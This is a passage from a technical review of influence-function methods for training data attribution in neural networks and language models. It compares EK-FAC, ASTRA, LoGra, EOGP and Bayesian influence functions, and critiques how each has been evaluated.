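One can also unroll forwards. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* updates the parameters' response to removing an example alongside the parameters themselves:

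rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) rₜ + (ηₜδₜ/B) gₜ

This method needs no stored history, and the final r works for any query. But each r covers only one training example or group of examples, so the method suits someone who already knows which data they might remove.

MAGIC's high scores also come from predicting an easier target. The method differentiates one training run with its initialisation and batch order fixed. If the retrained models keep both, the test contains no seed noise. Bae and colleagues instead tested how well EK-FAC and SOURCE predict an average over models retrained with new seeds.

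### Separating the causes of a low score

A low LDS can come from errors in the curvature matrix, from the assumptions behind influence functions or from randomness in training. Linear regression helps separate the first two causes because R is zero, there is only one layer and the Kronecker product is exact, so the curvature matrix contains essentially no error. When Bae and colleagues trained a linear regression model for three epochs, influence functions still predicted retraining less well than SOURCE with a single segment. The gap shrank as they trained for longer. When they solved for the exact optimum before and after removing data, influence functions correlated highly with the results, even for the removal of a single example. The lower accuracy after three epochs therefore came from the assumption that training had converged.

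In neural networks, by contrast, every method's LDS fell sharply when Bae and colleagues removed one example at a time. Removing a single example usually changes a network less than retraining with a new seed does, so the measured outcomes are mostly noise.

Randomness affects the evaluation and the scores separately. For the evaluation, the seed-noise formula of Vary and colleagues gives an LDS ceiling of 0.92 for CIFAR-10 with the 20 seeds that Bae and colleagues used. If Fashion-MNIST is as noisy as CIFAR-10, the ceiling with its ten seeds is 0.86. Seed noise in the evaluation therefore can't explain most of the gap between EK-FAC's 0.30 and a perfect score.

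The scores also depend on which trained model is used to compute them. Averaging EK-FAC's scores over ten models raised its LDS on Fashion-MNIST from 0.30 to 0.45, so a large part of the shortfall was specific to individual models. The same averaging raised TracIn's LDS by only 0.01, which suggests that its errors are mostly systematic.

Averaging doesn't remove the systematic part of the curvature error. The small-network results of Hong and colleagues and the better-converged solves of Wang and colleagues indicate that this error also lowers the LDS. But even with a perfect matrix and a perfect solver, the attribution score would not account for early stopping or the order of the data.

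### Changes in the distribution of trained models

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats randomness in training as part of what attribution should predict. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of models, and removing an example can change that distribution without changing its average. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the mean prediction most. Removing a neighbouring point shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. The usual LDS can't detect this kind of influence because it averages the outputs over seeds first.

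Influence scores can still predict such changes if one has several trained models. For each model, one computes its output X and the predicted shift c from removing the example, then compares the values of X with those of X + c. For small shifts, the change in variance is approximately

Var(X + c) − Var(X) ≈ 2 Cov(X, c)

An example can thus have an average influence of zero and still affect the variance. If removing it raises the outputs that were already high and lowers those that were low, the variance increases. The paper found MNIST images that were predicted to change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed the predictions. Someone auditing a model for rare failures might care more about the variance than the mean, since a wider distribution makes extreme behaviour more likely in any one training run.

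### A comparison with Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, estimate influence without any curvature matrix. They start at the trained parameters and take many noisy gradient steps, with a penalty that pulls the parameters back towards the start. At each step they record the loss on every training example and query. The influence of zₘ on the output f is then

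−Cov(L(zₘ, θ), f(θ))

where the covariance is over the recorded steps. If the sampled parameters are roughly Gaussian, their covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the damped Hessian, so the leading term is the ordinary damped influence score. The method makes no Kronecker assumption, but it needs enough samples and suitable settings.

Kreer and colleagues found that the Bayesian scores and EK-FAC had similar LDS values on CIFAR-10 with a two-million-parameter network. EK-FAC was slightly ahead when they scored a large share of the training set and slightly behind when they scored a small share. Both did better than TRAK and plain gradient dot products.

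The sampler and EK-FAC gave similar results but used very different damping. The sampler multiplied the average loss by 200 and used a penalty of strength 10,000, which corresponds to λ = 10,000/200 = 50, while EK-FAC used λ = 10⁻⁸. If most of the network's curvature is well below 50, the two methods were inverting very different matrices, so their similar results provide little evidence about whether EK-FAC's inverse is accurate.

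The standard LDS ranks the data subsets for each query. According to the formula in their paper, Kreer and colleagues instead ranked the queries within each subset and averaged over subsets. A method can do well on their version by predicting which queries are hard in general. They also computed the scores on a model trained for eight epochs but retrained for only one. Their values are therefore not comparable with those of Bae and colleagues.

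Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with five seeds. Within each seed, EK-FAC, the Bayesian method and gradient dot products gave consistent results, but the LDS varied substantially between seeds. They conclude that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions miss the true effect of individual examples. A simpler possible explanation is noise in the evaluation, since they trained only one model per subset. Curvature error is unlikely to have caused the variation, because the LDS also varied for gradient dot products, which use no curvature.

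Kreer and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model, Pythia-14M, on Wikipedia text. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.221, plain gradient dot products 0.198, and the Bayesian method 0.110, even after a wide search for good settings. The standard deviations were all above 0.1. The researchers attribute the Bayesian method's low score to the difficulty of sampling from language models.

EK-FAC's small lead over dot products may instead be due to the short training runs. Each retrained model saw about 2,048 sequences in batches of 256, which is only eight updates. Over so few updates, curvature has little effect on the outcome, so correcting for it helps little. Unrolling gives nearly the plain gradient multiplied by a constant, apart from the Adam-type optimizer's rescaling. If this explanation is right, EK-FAC's lead should grow with the number of updates, which longer fine-tuning would test.

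### Different results from repeated runs

Kreer and colleagues also computed EK-FAC scores for Pythia-2.8B with Kronfluence and sometimes got different results when they repeated the calculation with the same settings. They don't give the size or frequency of the differences. They think the cause is probably the random labels that EK-FAC samples from the model.

That is possible, but they fitted the factors on a million text samples. For Gaussian pseudo-gradients, an eigenvalue estimated from that many samples would have an error of about 0.3%. To save memory, they also stored the covariances and eigenvalues in bf16, which can introduce a much larger error. The order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary between runs, and with bf16 the order affects the result. Fixing the random seed for the labels would help to tell the explanations apart, because if the scores still changed, sampling could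 not be the only cause.

The choice of candidates may have made the instability in the rankings more visible. Kreer and colleagues scored just 400 training sequences, and the top results of both methods had no obvious connection to the query. If no sequence had much influence, many scores may have been close enough for small errors to reorder them. The top results might be more stable in a search of a large corpus with a few clearly influential documents. Anyone who relies on a particular ranking can check its stability by refitting the factors with a new seed and comparing the top results.

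### Known causes in pretraining data

Retraining can also identify which data taught a model something, to test whether the scores find those data. Sindlinger and colleagues did this for language models trained from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. They picked a property of text, such as a grammatical construction, and removed every sentence in which their filters found it. They then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, and kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong. Finally, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the property.

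For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Training sentences were ranked by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. This removes much of the influence from words the two versions share.

The table gives results for the largest model. The accuracy columns show how often the model preferred the correct sentence. The other columns show what percentage of the top ten sentences contained the construction. The search covered 500,000 sentences and used the same damping and compression for both methods.

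| Construction | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, filtered corpus | Top ten, EK-FAC | Top ten, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 90.0 | 88.8 |
| Word order in "which" questions | 58.7 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation | 86.0 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 49.1 |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0 | 49.9 | 37.3 | 37.6 |

The eigenvalue correction raised the average only from 55.9% to 56.1%. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore used K-FAC for their main experiments, which searched five million sentences. They used a version that needed less compute and averaged 54.1% on the smaller search. This version did better than TrackStar and plain gradient similarity on all four constructions.

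These percentages measure accuracy differently from the LDS. A sentence without the construction can still help the model learn it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues found related grammatical cues in most of the retrieved sentences that lacked the construction. A method can also find the construction without estimating influence. BM25, a standard keyword search, reached 100% on reflexives because the paired sentences differ only in the reflexive and the search looks for that word.

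The test is also insensitive to large changes in the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues compared these scores with a version that compresses only the query gradients, which is closer to what Grosse and colleagues did. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.75, yet the percentage of relevant sentences in the top ten was never more than six points below the best version's. Many sentences contain each construction, so two methods can pick different sentences and score equally well. The choice of compression changed the rankings far more than the eigenvalue correction did.

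### Why better curvature did not win on facts

Results were weaker for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used statements such as which country a city is the capital of, and removed sentences that mentioned both entities from the corpus. For less common entities, they also removed sentences that mentioned only one. Filtering lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage points on facts that the corpus supported. This left 52 usable facts for the model trained on general text and 261 for one trained on Wikipedia. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities for the general-text model, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

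The low percentages partly reflect a strict definition of success. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, and these counted as misses. But for less common entities, the filter had also removed such sentences, so the experiment can't rule them out as causes. Fragments without a finite verb, such as a place and a date, made up 22% of the top ten, and most of them also mentioned a correct entity. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling all gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. Ranking the same sentences without the scaling would test this explanation.

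TrackStar's lead on facts is surprising because its curvature matrix, an empirical Fisher, should be less faithful. Scaling to unit length can't explain the lead, since all three methods used it. The optimizer statistics that TrackStar normally includes can't explain it either, because Sindlinger and colleagues left them out.

Unlike K-FAC, TrackStar mixes a matrix computed from the query gradients into its curvature matrix, which reduces the weight of directions that many queries share. The factual queries follow a few templates, such as "X's place of birth is Y", so this step may suppress the template and leave the names. TrackStar also keeps correlations within each compressed block that a Kronecker product can't represent. Running TrackStar without the query matrix would show which of these differences matters. If TrackStar then lost its lead, the quality of its curvature approximation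 would not explain that lead.

Other results also show that curvature helps less reliably on language models than on small image classifiers. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Louis Jaburi and colleagues (2025) found that EK-FAC often did no better than plain gradient similarity in fine-tuning experiments, while Bergson's developers found that K-FAC predicted the removal of fine-tuning examples better than TrackStar. When Laura Ruis and colleagues (2025) applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, documents that supported a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

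Influence scores can still find useful evidence that a filter misses. William Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena and looked at influential sentences that their filters had not matched. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen sentences. However, random removal is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much the curvature matrix contributed.

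## Methods that reuse the EK-FAC factors

Most users of EK-FAC apply the fitted factors once per query, as an approximate inverse of the curvature matrix. Other methods use the same factors to speed up an accurate iterative solve, choose coordinates for compressing gradients, or trace a fine-tuned model's behaviour back to its pretraining data.

### Starting from EK-FAC and correcting it

ASTRA, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines EK-FAC with the iterative solver LiSSA. LiSSA avoids the structural errors that more compute can't remove from EK-FAC, but it converges very slowly along flat directions. ASTRA therefore uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales each step of the solver so that different directions converge at similar speeds.

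Let v be the query gradient, Ĝ the EK-FAC approximation and G̃ₖ an estimate of G from the k-th minibatch. ASTRA repeats

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − α (Ĝ + μI)⁻¹ [(G̃ₖ + λI) rₖ − v]

where α is the step size and μ is the preconditioner's own damping. The expression in square brackets measures how far rₖ is from solving (G + λI)r = v. Automatic differentiation supplies the product G̃ₖrₖ without forming the matrix.

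If r₀ = 0, the bracket is just −v. With α = 1 and μ = λ, the first step gives

r₁ = (Ĝ + λI)⁻¹ v

which is exactly EK-FAC's answer. ASTRA therefore starts from that answer and improves it. Apart from minibatch noise, the iteration settles only when (G + λI)r = v, an equation that doesn't contain Ĝ. Errors in EK-FAC affect how fast ASTRA converges but not what it converges to. The products with G̃ₖ also restore the cross-layer entries that EK-FAC drops.

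In the four-weight layer from the section on eigenvalue correction, the direction (0, 1, −1, 0) had zero true curvature, but EK-FAC assigned it a curvature of 4. With λ = 1, EK-FAC therefore returned 0.2 times the gradient instead of the gradient itself. With exact products and α = 1, the next two steps return 0.36 and 0.488 times the gradient, and the twentieth returns 0.988 times the gradient. Along (0, 1, 1, 0), EK-FAC's curvature is too low, so the steps overshoot but still converge. They would diverge if the true damped curvature were more than twice EK-FAC's, which is one reason to use a smaller step size in practice.

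### What the extra iterations achieve

Wang and colleagues used 200 iterations per query on most tasks and 300 for GPT-2. With 16 sequences per batch, one GPT-2 solve processes 4,800 sequences, slightly more than the 4,656 in the training set. Searching a large corpus for a single query takes far more computation than the solve. However, many queries can share one pass over the training gradients, while each needs its own solve.

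In experiments on regression, image classification and language modelling, ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Both methods used the same λ, derived from the learning rate and number of training steps as in SOURCE, so damping can't explain the difference. ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA reached 0.6 with averaging, against 0.25 for EK-FAC.

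The ResNet-9 result may overstate ASTRA's benefit for transformers. For convolutions, K-FAC also assumes that gradients at different image positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics. ASTRA also corrects the errors from these assumptions, which don't arise in a transformer's MLP layers.

Averaging scores over several models helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC, probably because averaging doesn't remove the errors caused by EK-FAC's structural assumptions. On Fashion-MNIST, ASTRA's more accurate solve improved the scores mainly after averaging, which suggests that randomness in training was the main limit on the accuracy of single-model scores.

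The ASTRA runs may not have converged in every direction. On MNIST, the listed settings are a step size of 0.00052, halved every 50 iterations, and momentum of 0.9. The momentum makes the effective steps about ten times larger, so they add up to about 0.49 over 200 iterations. If the step size applies directly to the formula above, these steps would remove 99% of the error in a direction where EK-FAC's damped curvature is ten times too low, but only 5% where it is ten times too high. ASTRA would then have corrected mainly the directions that EK-FAC overweights, and longer runs might raise the LDS further.

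### Stopping early adds damping

Starting from zero, J steps of a plain iterative solver multiply the gradient's component along a direction with curvature h by

[1 − (1 − α(h + λ))ᴶ] / (h + λ)

Along steep directions this is close to the correct factor, 1/(h + λ). Along very flat ones it is close to αJ, however small h and λ are. The simpler expression

1 / (h + λ + 1/(αJ))

has the same two limits and, for small α, is never more than about 30% away in between. This is where the extra damping of 1/(αJ) in the first section came from.

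This extra damping can be much larger than the λ the user chose. When Wang and colleagues tuned the plain solver, the best step size was 1 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. After 200 steps, the extra damping is 0.005 on MNIST, about the same as the chosen λ of 0.0052, but 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is 36 times the chosen 0.014. ASTRA worked with a step size of 0.01 on all four datasets in this comparison and usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations.

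A test on a small language model shows a similar mismatch. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared each method's scores with reference scores from conjugate gradients. The rank correlation was 0.612 for EK-FAC, 0.518 for LiSSA and 0.219 for plain gradient dot products. LiSSA ran for up to 10,000 steps with λ = 0.0001 and a scaling factor of 0.001. If that factor is α, stopping at 10,000 steps added damping of 0.1, a thousand times the intended value. LiSSA still took 75 minutes per query, while EK-FAC took under 4 seconds after 70 minutes of fitting. The reference scores came from a minibatch version of conjugate gradients, which tends to struggle with noisy matrix-vector products, so errors in the reference may partly explain why the correlations are below 1.

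Stopping LiSSA early may also explain why it tied with EK-FAC in Grosse and colleagues' PBRF tests. On the concrete-strength dataset, LiSSA ran for only about a thousand steps, so even a step size of 0.1 would have added damping of about 0.01. EK-FAC could then match LiSSA and still be less accurate than a converged solve. Repeating the PBRF test with ASTRA, which Wang and colleagues evaluated only by LDS, would check this explanation.

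### The importance of low-curvature directions

Wang and colleagues tested how much information about influence the flat directions contain, since underweighting them would do little harm if they contained little. Using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with λ = 0.0001, they sorted EK-FAC's eigenvectors into five nested groups, the smallest containing only those with eigenvalues above 0.1 and the largest all those above 0.00001. They projected the current solutions of ASTRA and the plain solver onto each group during the runs and computed the LDS from each projection alone.

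Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. These directions also converged first, and the LDS kept rising afterwards as the lower-curvature directions converged. This was most visible without preconditioning, which removes much of the difference in convergence speed.

The groups come from EK-FAC's eigenbasis, since the true one required too much computation, so each group mixes directions of different true curvature. The damping λ in this experiment was also about 50 times smaller than in the main MNIST comparison. Wang and colleagues chose it to make the effect of flat directions visible, and note that it widened ASTRA's lead over the plain solver. With ordinary damping, discarding the flattest directions might matter less.

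### LoGra and the choice of coordinates

A full gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 2 bytes per number, so EK-FAC users recompute the training gradients for each new batch of queries instead of storing them. Compressed gradients are small enough to store, so one pass over the data can serve all later queries.

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, compress each layer's gradient with a method called LoGra. It uses two small matrices, P_A for the activations and P_S for the gradients at the layer's output, and stores

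Σₜ (P_A aₜ) ⊗ (P_S sₜ)

where sₜ comes from the actual training loss. LoGra never forms the full gradient. For an 8-billion-parameter model compressed to about 4,000 numbers, the projection matrices take up roughly 1 GB, while a projection without this structure would need 128 TB.

LoGra can use the K-FAC statistics to choose which directions to keep. One version fills P_A with the eigenvectors of A that have the largest eigenvalues, and P_S with the corresponding eigenvectors of S. Another version fills both matrices at random. LoGra then computes the curvature matrix directly in the compressed coordinates, including the correlations between those coordinates, so K-FAC's errors affect only the choice of directions.

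Choosing the two sets of eigenvectors separately can miss important pairs. Suppose A and S both have eigenvalues 1, 0.1 and 0.05, and LoGra keeps two eigenvectors of each. It keeps the direction with curvature 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 but drops the one with 1 × 0.05 = 0.05.

In retraining tests with a Fashion-MNIST network, ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 on WikiText, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly better than the other baselines. Directions chosen from K-FAC statistics worked better than random ones on the two image tasks but not on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect that their K-FAC statistics were unsuitable for transformers because the statistics ignored weight sharing across tokens. They therefore used random directions in their large-scale experiment, so it did not test K-FAC's value for compression.

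That experiment searched a billion tokens of web text with Llama3-8B-Instruct on one A100 GPU. LoGra's compressed gradients took up 3.5 TB, compared with 89 GB for EK-FAC's factors. But LoGra scored 79,004 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, almost 6,500 times as many as EK-FAC's 12.2. Much of the gap comes from batching, since LoGra handled 256 queries at a time and EK-FAC only four. When both handled four at a time, LoGra was 131 times faster.

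Choe and colleagues estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU-hours for 256 queries. At the measured speeds, LoGra would need about 60 hours to store the gradients and under two to score them. Users with only a few queries and no plans for more would gain much less from LoGra.

### One bit per coordinate

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) uses EK-FAC more directly. Its method, EOGP, first multiplies the query and training gradients by the inverse square root of the damped curvature, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with K-FAC. With EK-FAC, this half-whitening rotates each gradient into the Kronecker eigenbasis and divides each coordinate by the square root of its damped eigenvalue.

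EOGP then compresses each weight matrix's part of the gradient in three steps:

1. Keep the coordinates with the largest EK-FAC eigenvalues, 262,144 of them for the larger models.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to these coordinates on a sample of training examples, and keep the leading components, typically 2,048.
3. Store only the sign of each component, plus one number for their average size.

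For example, the components (3, −1, 2, −2) become the signs (+, −, +, −) and the number 2. The query keeps its exact values, which takes little extra space because the query isn't in the store.

PCA captures correlations between the coordinates, which EK-FAC ignores, but it can't recover anything lost in the first step.

The table shows the storage per training example for OLMo 2, a family of open language models, with 2,048 components per weight matrix.

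| Model size | Full gradient at 2 bytes per number | EOGP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.1 GB | 29 KB |
| 7 billion | 13.0 GB | 58 KB |
| 13 billion | 25.4 GB | 72 KB |
| 32 billion | 62.4 GB | 116 KB |

The largest model's gradients shrink by a factor of about 540,000, but its PCA matrices add 481 GB. The matrices take up more space than the compressed gradients until the store holds about four million examples. Keeping 256 components reduces the matrices to 60 GB, and a variant that replaces PCA with a structured random projection doesn't need them.

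Heo and colleagues tested the methods' accuracy by retraining GPT-2 on WikiText-2, where a full gradient takes up 162 MB. EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGra and the other compression methods had with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its LDS came close to that of uncompressed K-FAC. Removing the training examples that EOGP ranked highest also increased the retrained model's perplexity (its uncertainty about the next token) more than removing those chosen by the other compression methods.

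Storing only the sign of each coordinate changes the scores little. On GPT-2, the median correlation between scores from signs and from 16-bit numbers was between 0.89 and 0.92. The same rounding worked badly for LoGra at 96 KB, where the correlation was 0.09 when LoGra used random directions and −0.36 when it used K-FAC directions. The difference is probably because half-whitening makes the coordinates more similar in size, so replacing each size with the average size loses less. Storing only signs also fits about 16 times as many coordinates in the same space.

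Retraining the OLMo models would have taken too much compute, so Heo and colleagues measured agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC instead. At all four model sizes, EOGP agreed with EK-FAC more closely than the other methods did with the same storage. They justified this test on GPT-2, where agreement on the 20 highest-ranked examples had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the LDS across 28 configurations. This supports using agreement with EK-FAC to rank compressed methods that are mostly less accurate than EK-FAC. The same test would be a poor way to judge ASTRA, because its departures from EK-FAC are often improvements.

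### What compression throws away

EOGP and the K-FAC version of LoGra both discard low-curvature directions, which seems to conflict with the finding that those directions matter. A formula from Choe and colleagues helps to reconcile the two. Dividing by curvature gives flat directions more weight, but gradients also tend to be smaller along them, with a mean square of about h. If c is a gradient's component divided by √h, so that its typical size is 1, the damped influence score becomes

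Σ h/(h + λ) × c_q c_m

where the sum runs over eigenvectors, q is the query and m is the training example. A direction therefore counts almost fully if its curvature is well above λ, and very little if it is well below.

Whether a direction is safe to discard therefore depends on λ. A direction with curvature 0.001 has a weight of 0.91 when λ = 0.0001, as in the experiment on flat directions, but only 0.09 when λ = 0.01. Heo and colleagues set λ to a tenth of each weight matrix's mean eigenvalue. When a few very large eigenvalues raise that mean far above most of the others, many directions have little weight even before compression.

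Many directions with little weight can together have a large effect. If their terms are independent, a million directions with a weight of 0.09 typically add up to about 90, while a thousand directions with a weight of 1 add up to about 32. For the 32-billion-parameter model, EOGP's first step keeps an average of 0.4% of the coordinates in each weight matrix. The GPT-2 results suggest that the discarded coordinates matter little for predicting retraining on that task. The OLMo tests can't show this, because the EK-FAC reference used the same λ and would have suppressed the same directions. Retraining tests at several values of λ would show when compression becomes harmful.

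Compression is more likely to lose the scores of rare training examples. Heo and colleagues prove that PCA on half-whitened gradients minimises the worst error over possible queries of a limited size, but this error is an average over training examples. If one example in 100,000 has a gradient in a direction that no other example shares, dropping that direction barely changes the average error but erases the example's score. The 10,000 conversations used to fit the PCA on OLMo would probably not include such an example. One could shortlist examples by their compressed scores and rescore them with EK-FAC or ASTRA, but this wouldn't recover an example that the shortlist missed.

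### Separate factors for pretraining and fine-tuning

The ordinary influence function assumes that one training run produced the model. But most language models go through pretraining and then fine-tuning, often with a different loss. If fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for instance to classify text, one can't compute the pretraining loss on the final model. Bao and colleagues adapt an earlier formula by Hongge Chen and colleagues to connect the two stages.

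They assume that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained parameters θ_pt, so that the final parameters θ_ft minimise

L_ft(θ) + (κ/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where L_ft is the fine-tuning loss and κ sets the strength of the pull towards θ_pt. Extra weight on a pretraining example z shifts θ_pt, as in the ordinary influence function. Differentiating the condition for the minimum shows that a small shift in θ_pt moves θ_ft by κ(H_ft + κI)⁻¹ times that shift. The influence of z on an output f of the fine-tuned model is therefore

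−κ ∇f(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + κI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L_pt(z, θ_pt)

where H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the two losses. Bao and colleagues replace both with damped EK-FAC approximations. They fit one set of factors to the pretrained model on pretraining data and another to the fine-tuned model on fine-tuning data. A program can apply both inverses to the query gradient, after which it needs only dot products with the pretraining gradients.

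Along a direction with fine-tuning curvature h, the final model keeps a fraction κ/(h + κ) of the shift from pretraining. With κ = 0.0001, the largest value in the experiments, fine-tuning erases 99% of the shift along a direction with h = 0.01. This is plausible only if fine-tuning runs long enough to determine the parameters along that direction.

To support the assumption of closeness, Bao and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved two models. In both cases the distance was at most 8% of the size of the pretrained weights. That shows that the parameters stayed close, but not that a weak penalty describes why. Real fine-tuning often stays close because it is short. After K steps of gradient descent with learning rate η, the fraction kept is (1 − ηh)ᴷ, which roughly matches a κ of 1/(ηK). With η = 0.00001 and 1,000 steps, κ would be 100, a million times larger than the value above.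 Almost all of the pretraining shift would then survive, and the fine-tuning factors would hardly affect the ranking. (Adam changes the effective step sizes, so this comparison is only rough.)

The quantitative test used BLOOMZ-560m, a fine-tuned language model with 560 million parameters. For questions such as where a person was born, the methods had to find sentences that state the answer. With damping of 0.000001 or less, the two-stage scores did better than ordinary influence scores from the fine-tuned model, keyword search and gradient dot products. With damping of 0.0001, the gradient-based methods differed little. Even the best results were far from perfect. The right answer was among the model's top three predictions for only 46% of the questions, so many queries may have had no learned fact to trace.

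The tests on dolly-v2-3b, an instruction-following model with about 3 billion parameters, were case studies without retraining. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model answered China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies and traces them to Japan. In a second case, the model produced a racist comment about Asians, and the top document was a joke definition full of stereotypes. Both documents are clearly related to the queries, but Bao and colleagues had already chosen the candidates by text similarity. Most candidates were therefore probably on topic before EK-FAC scored them, so these cases are weak evidence that the factors identify influence.

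Bao and colleagues included attention weights in both stages and measured the effect of leaving them out in a small-model experiment. Using only the MLP weights lowered EK-FAC's correlation with the reference from 0.612 to 0.523, a relative drop of 14.5%. They interpret the 14.5% as attention's share of the total influence, but a drop in correlation doesn't measure that share. Restricting EK-FAC to MLP layers also nearly eliminated its lead over LiSSA on this model.
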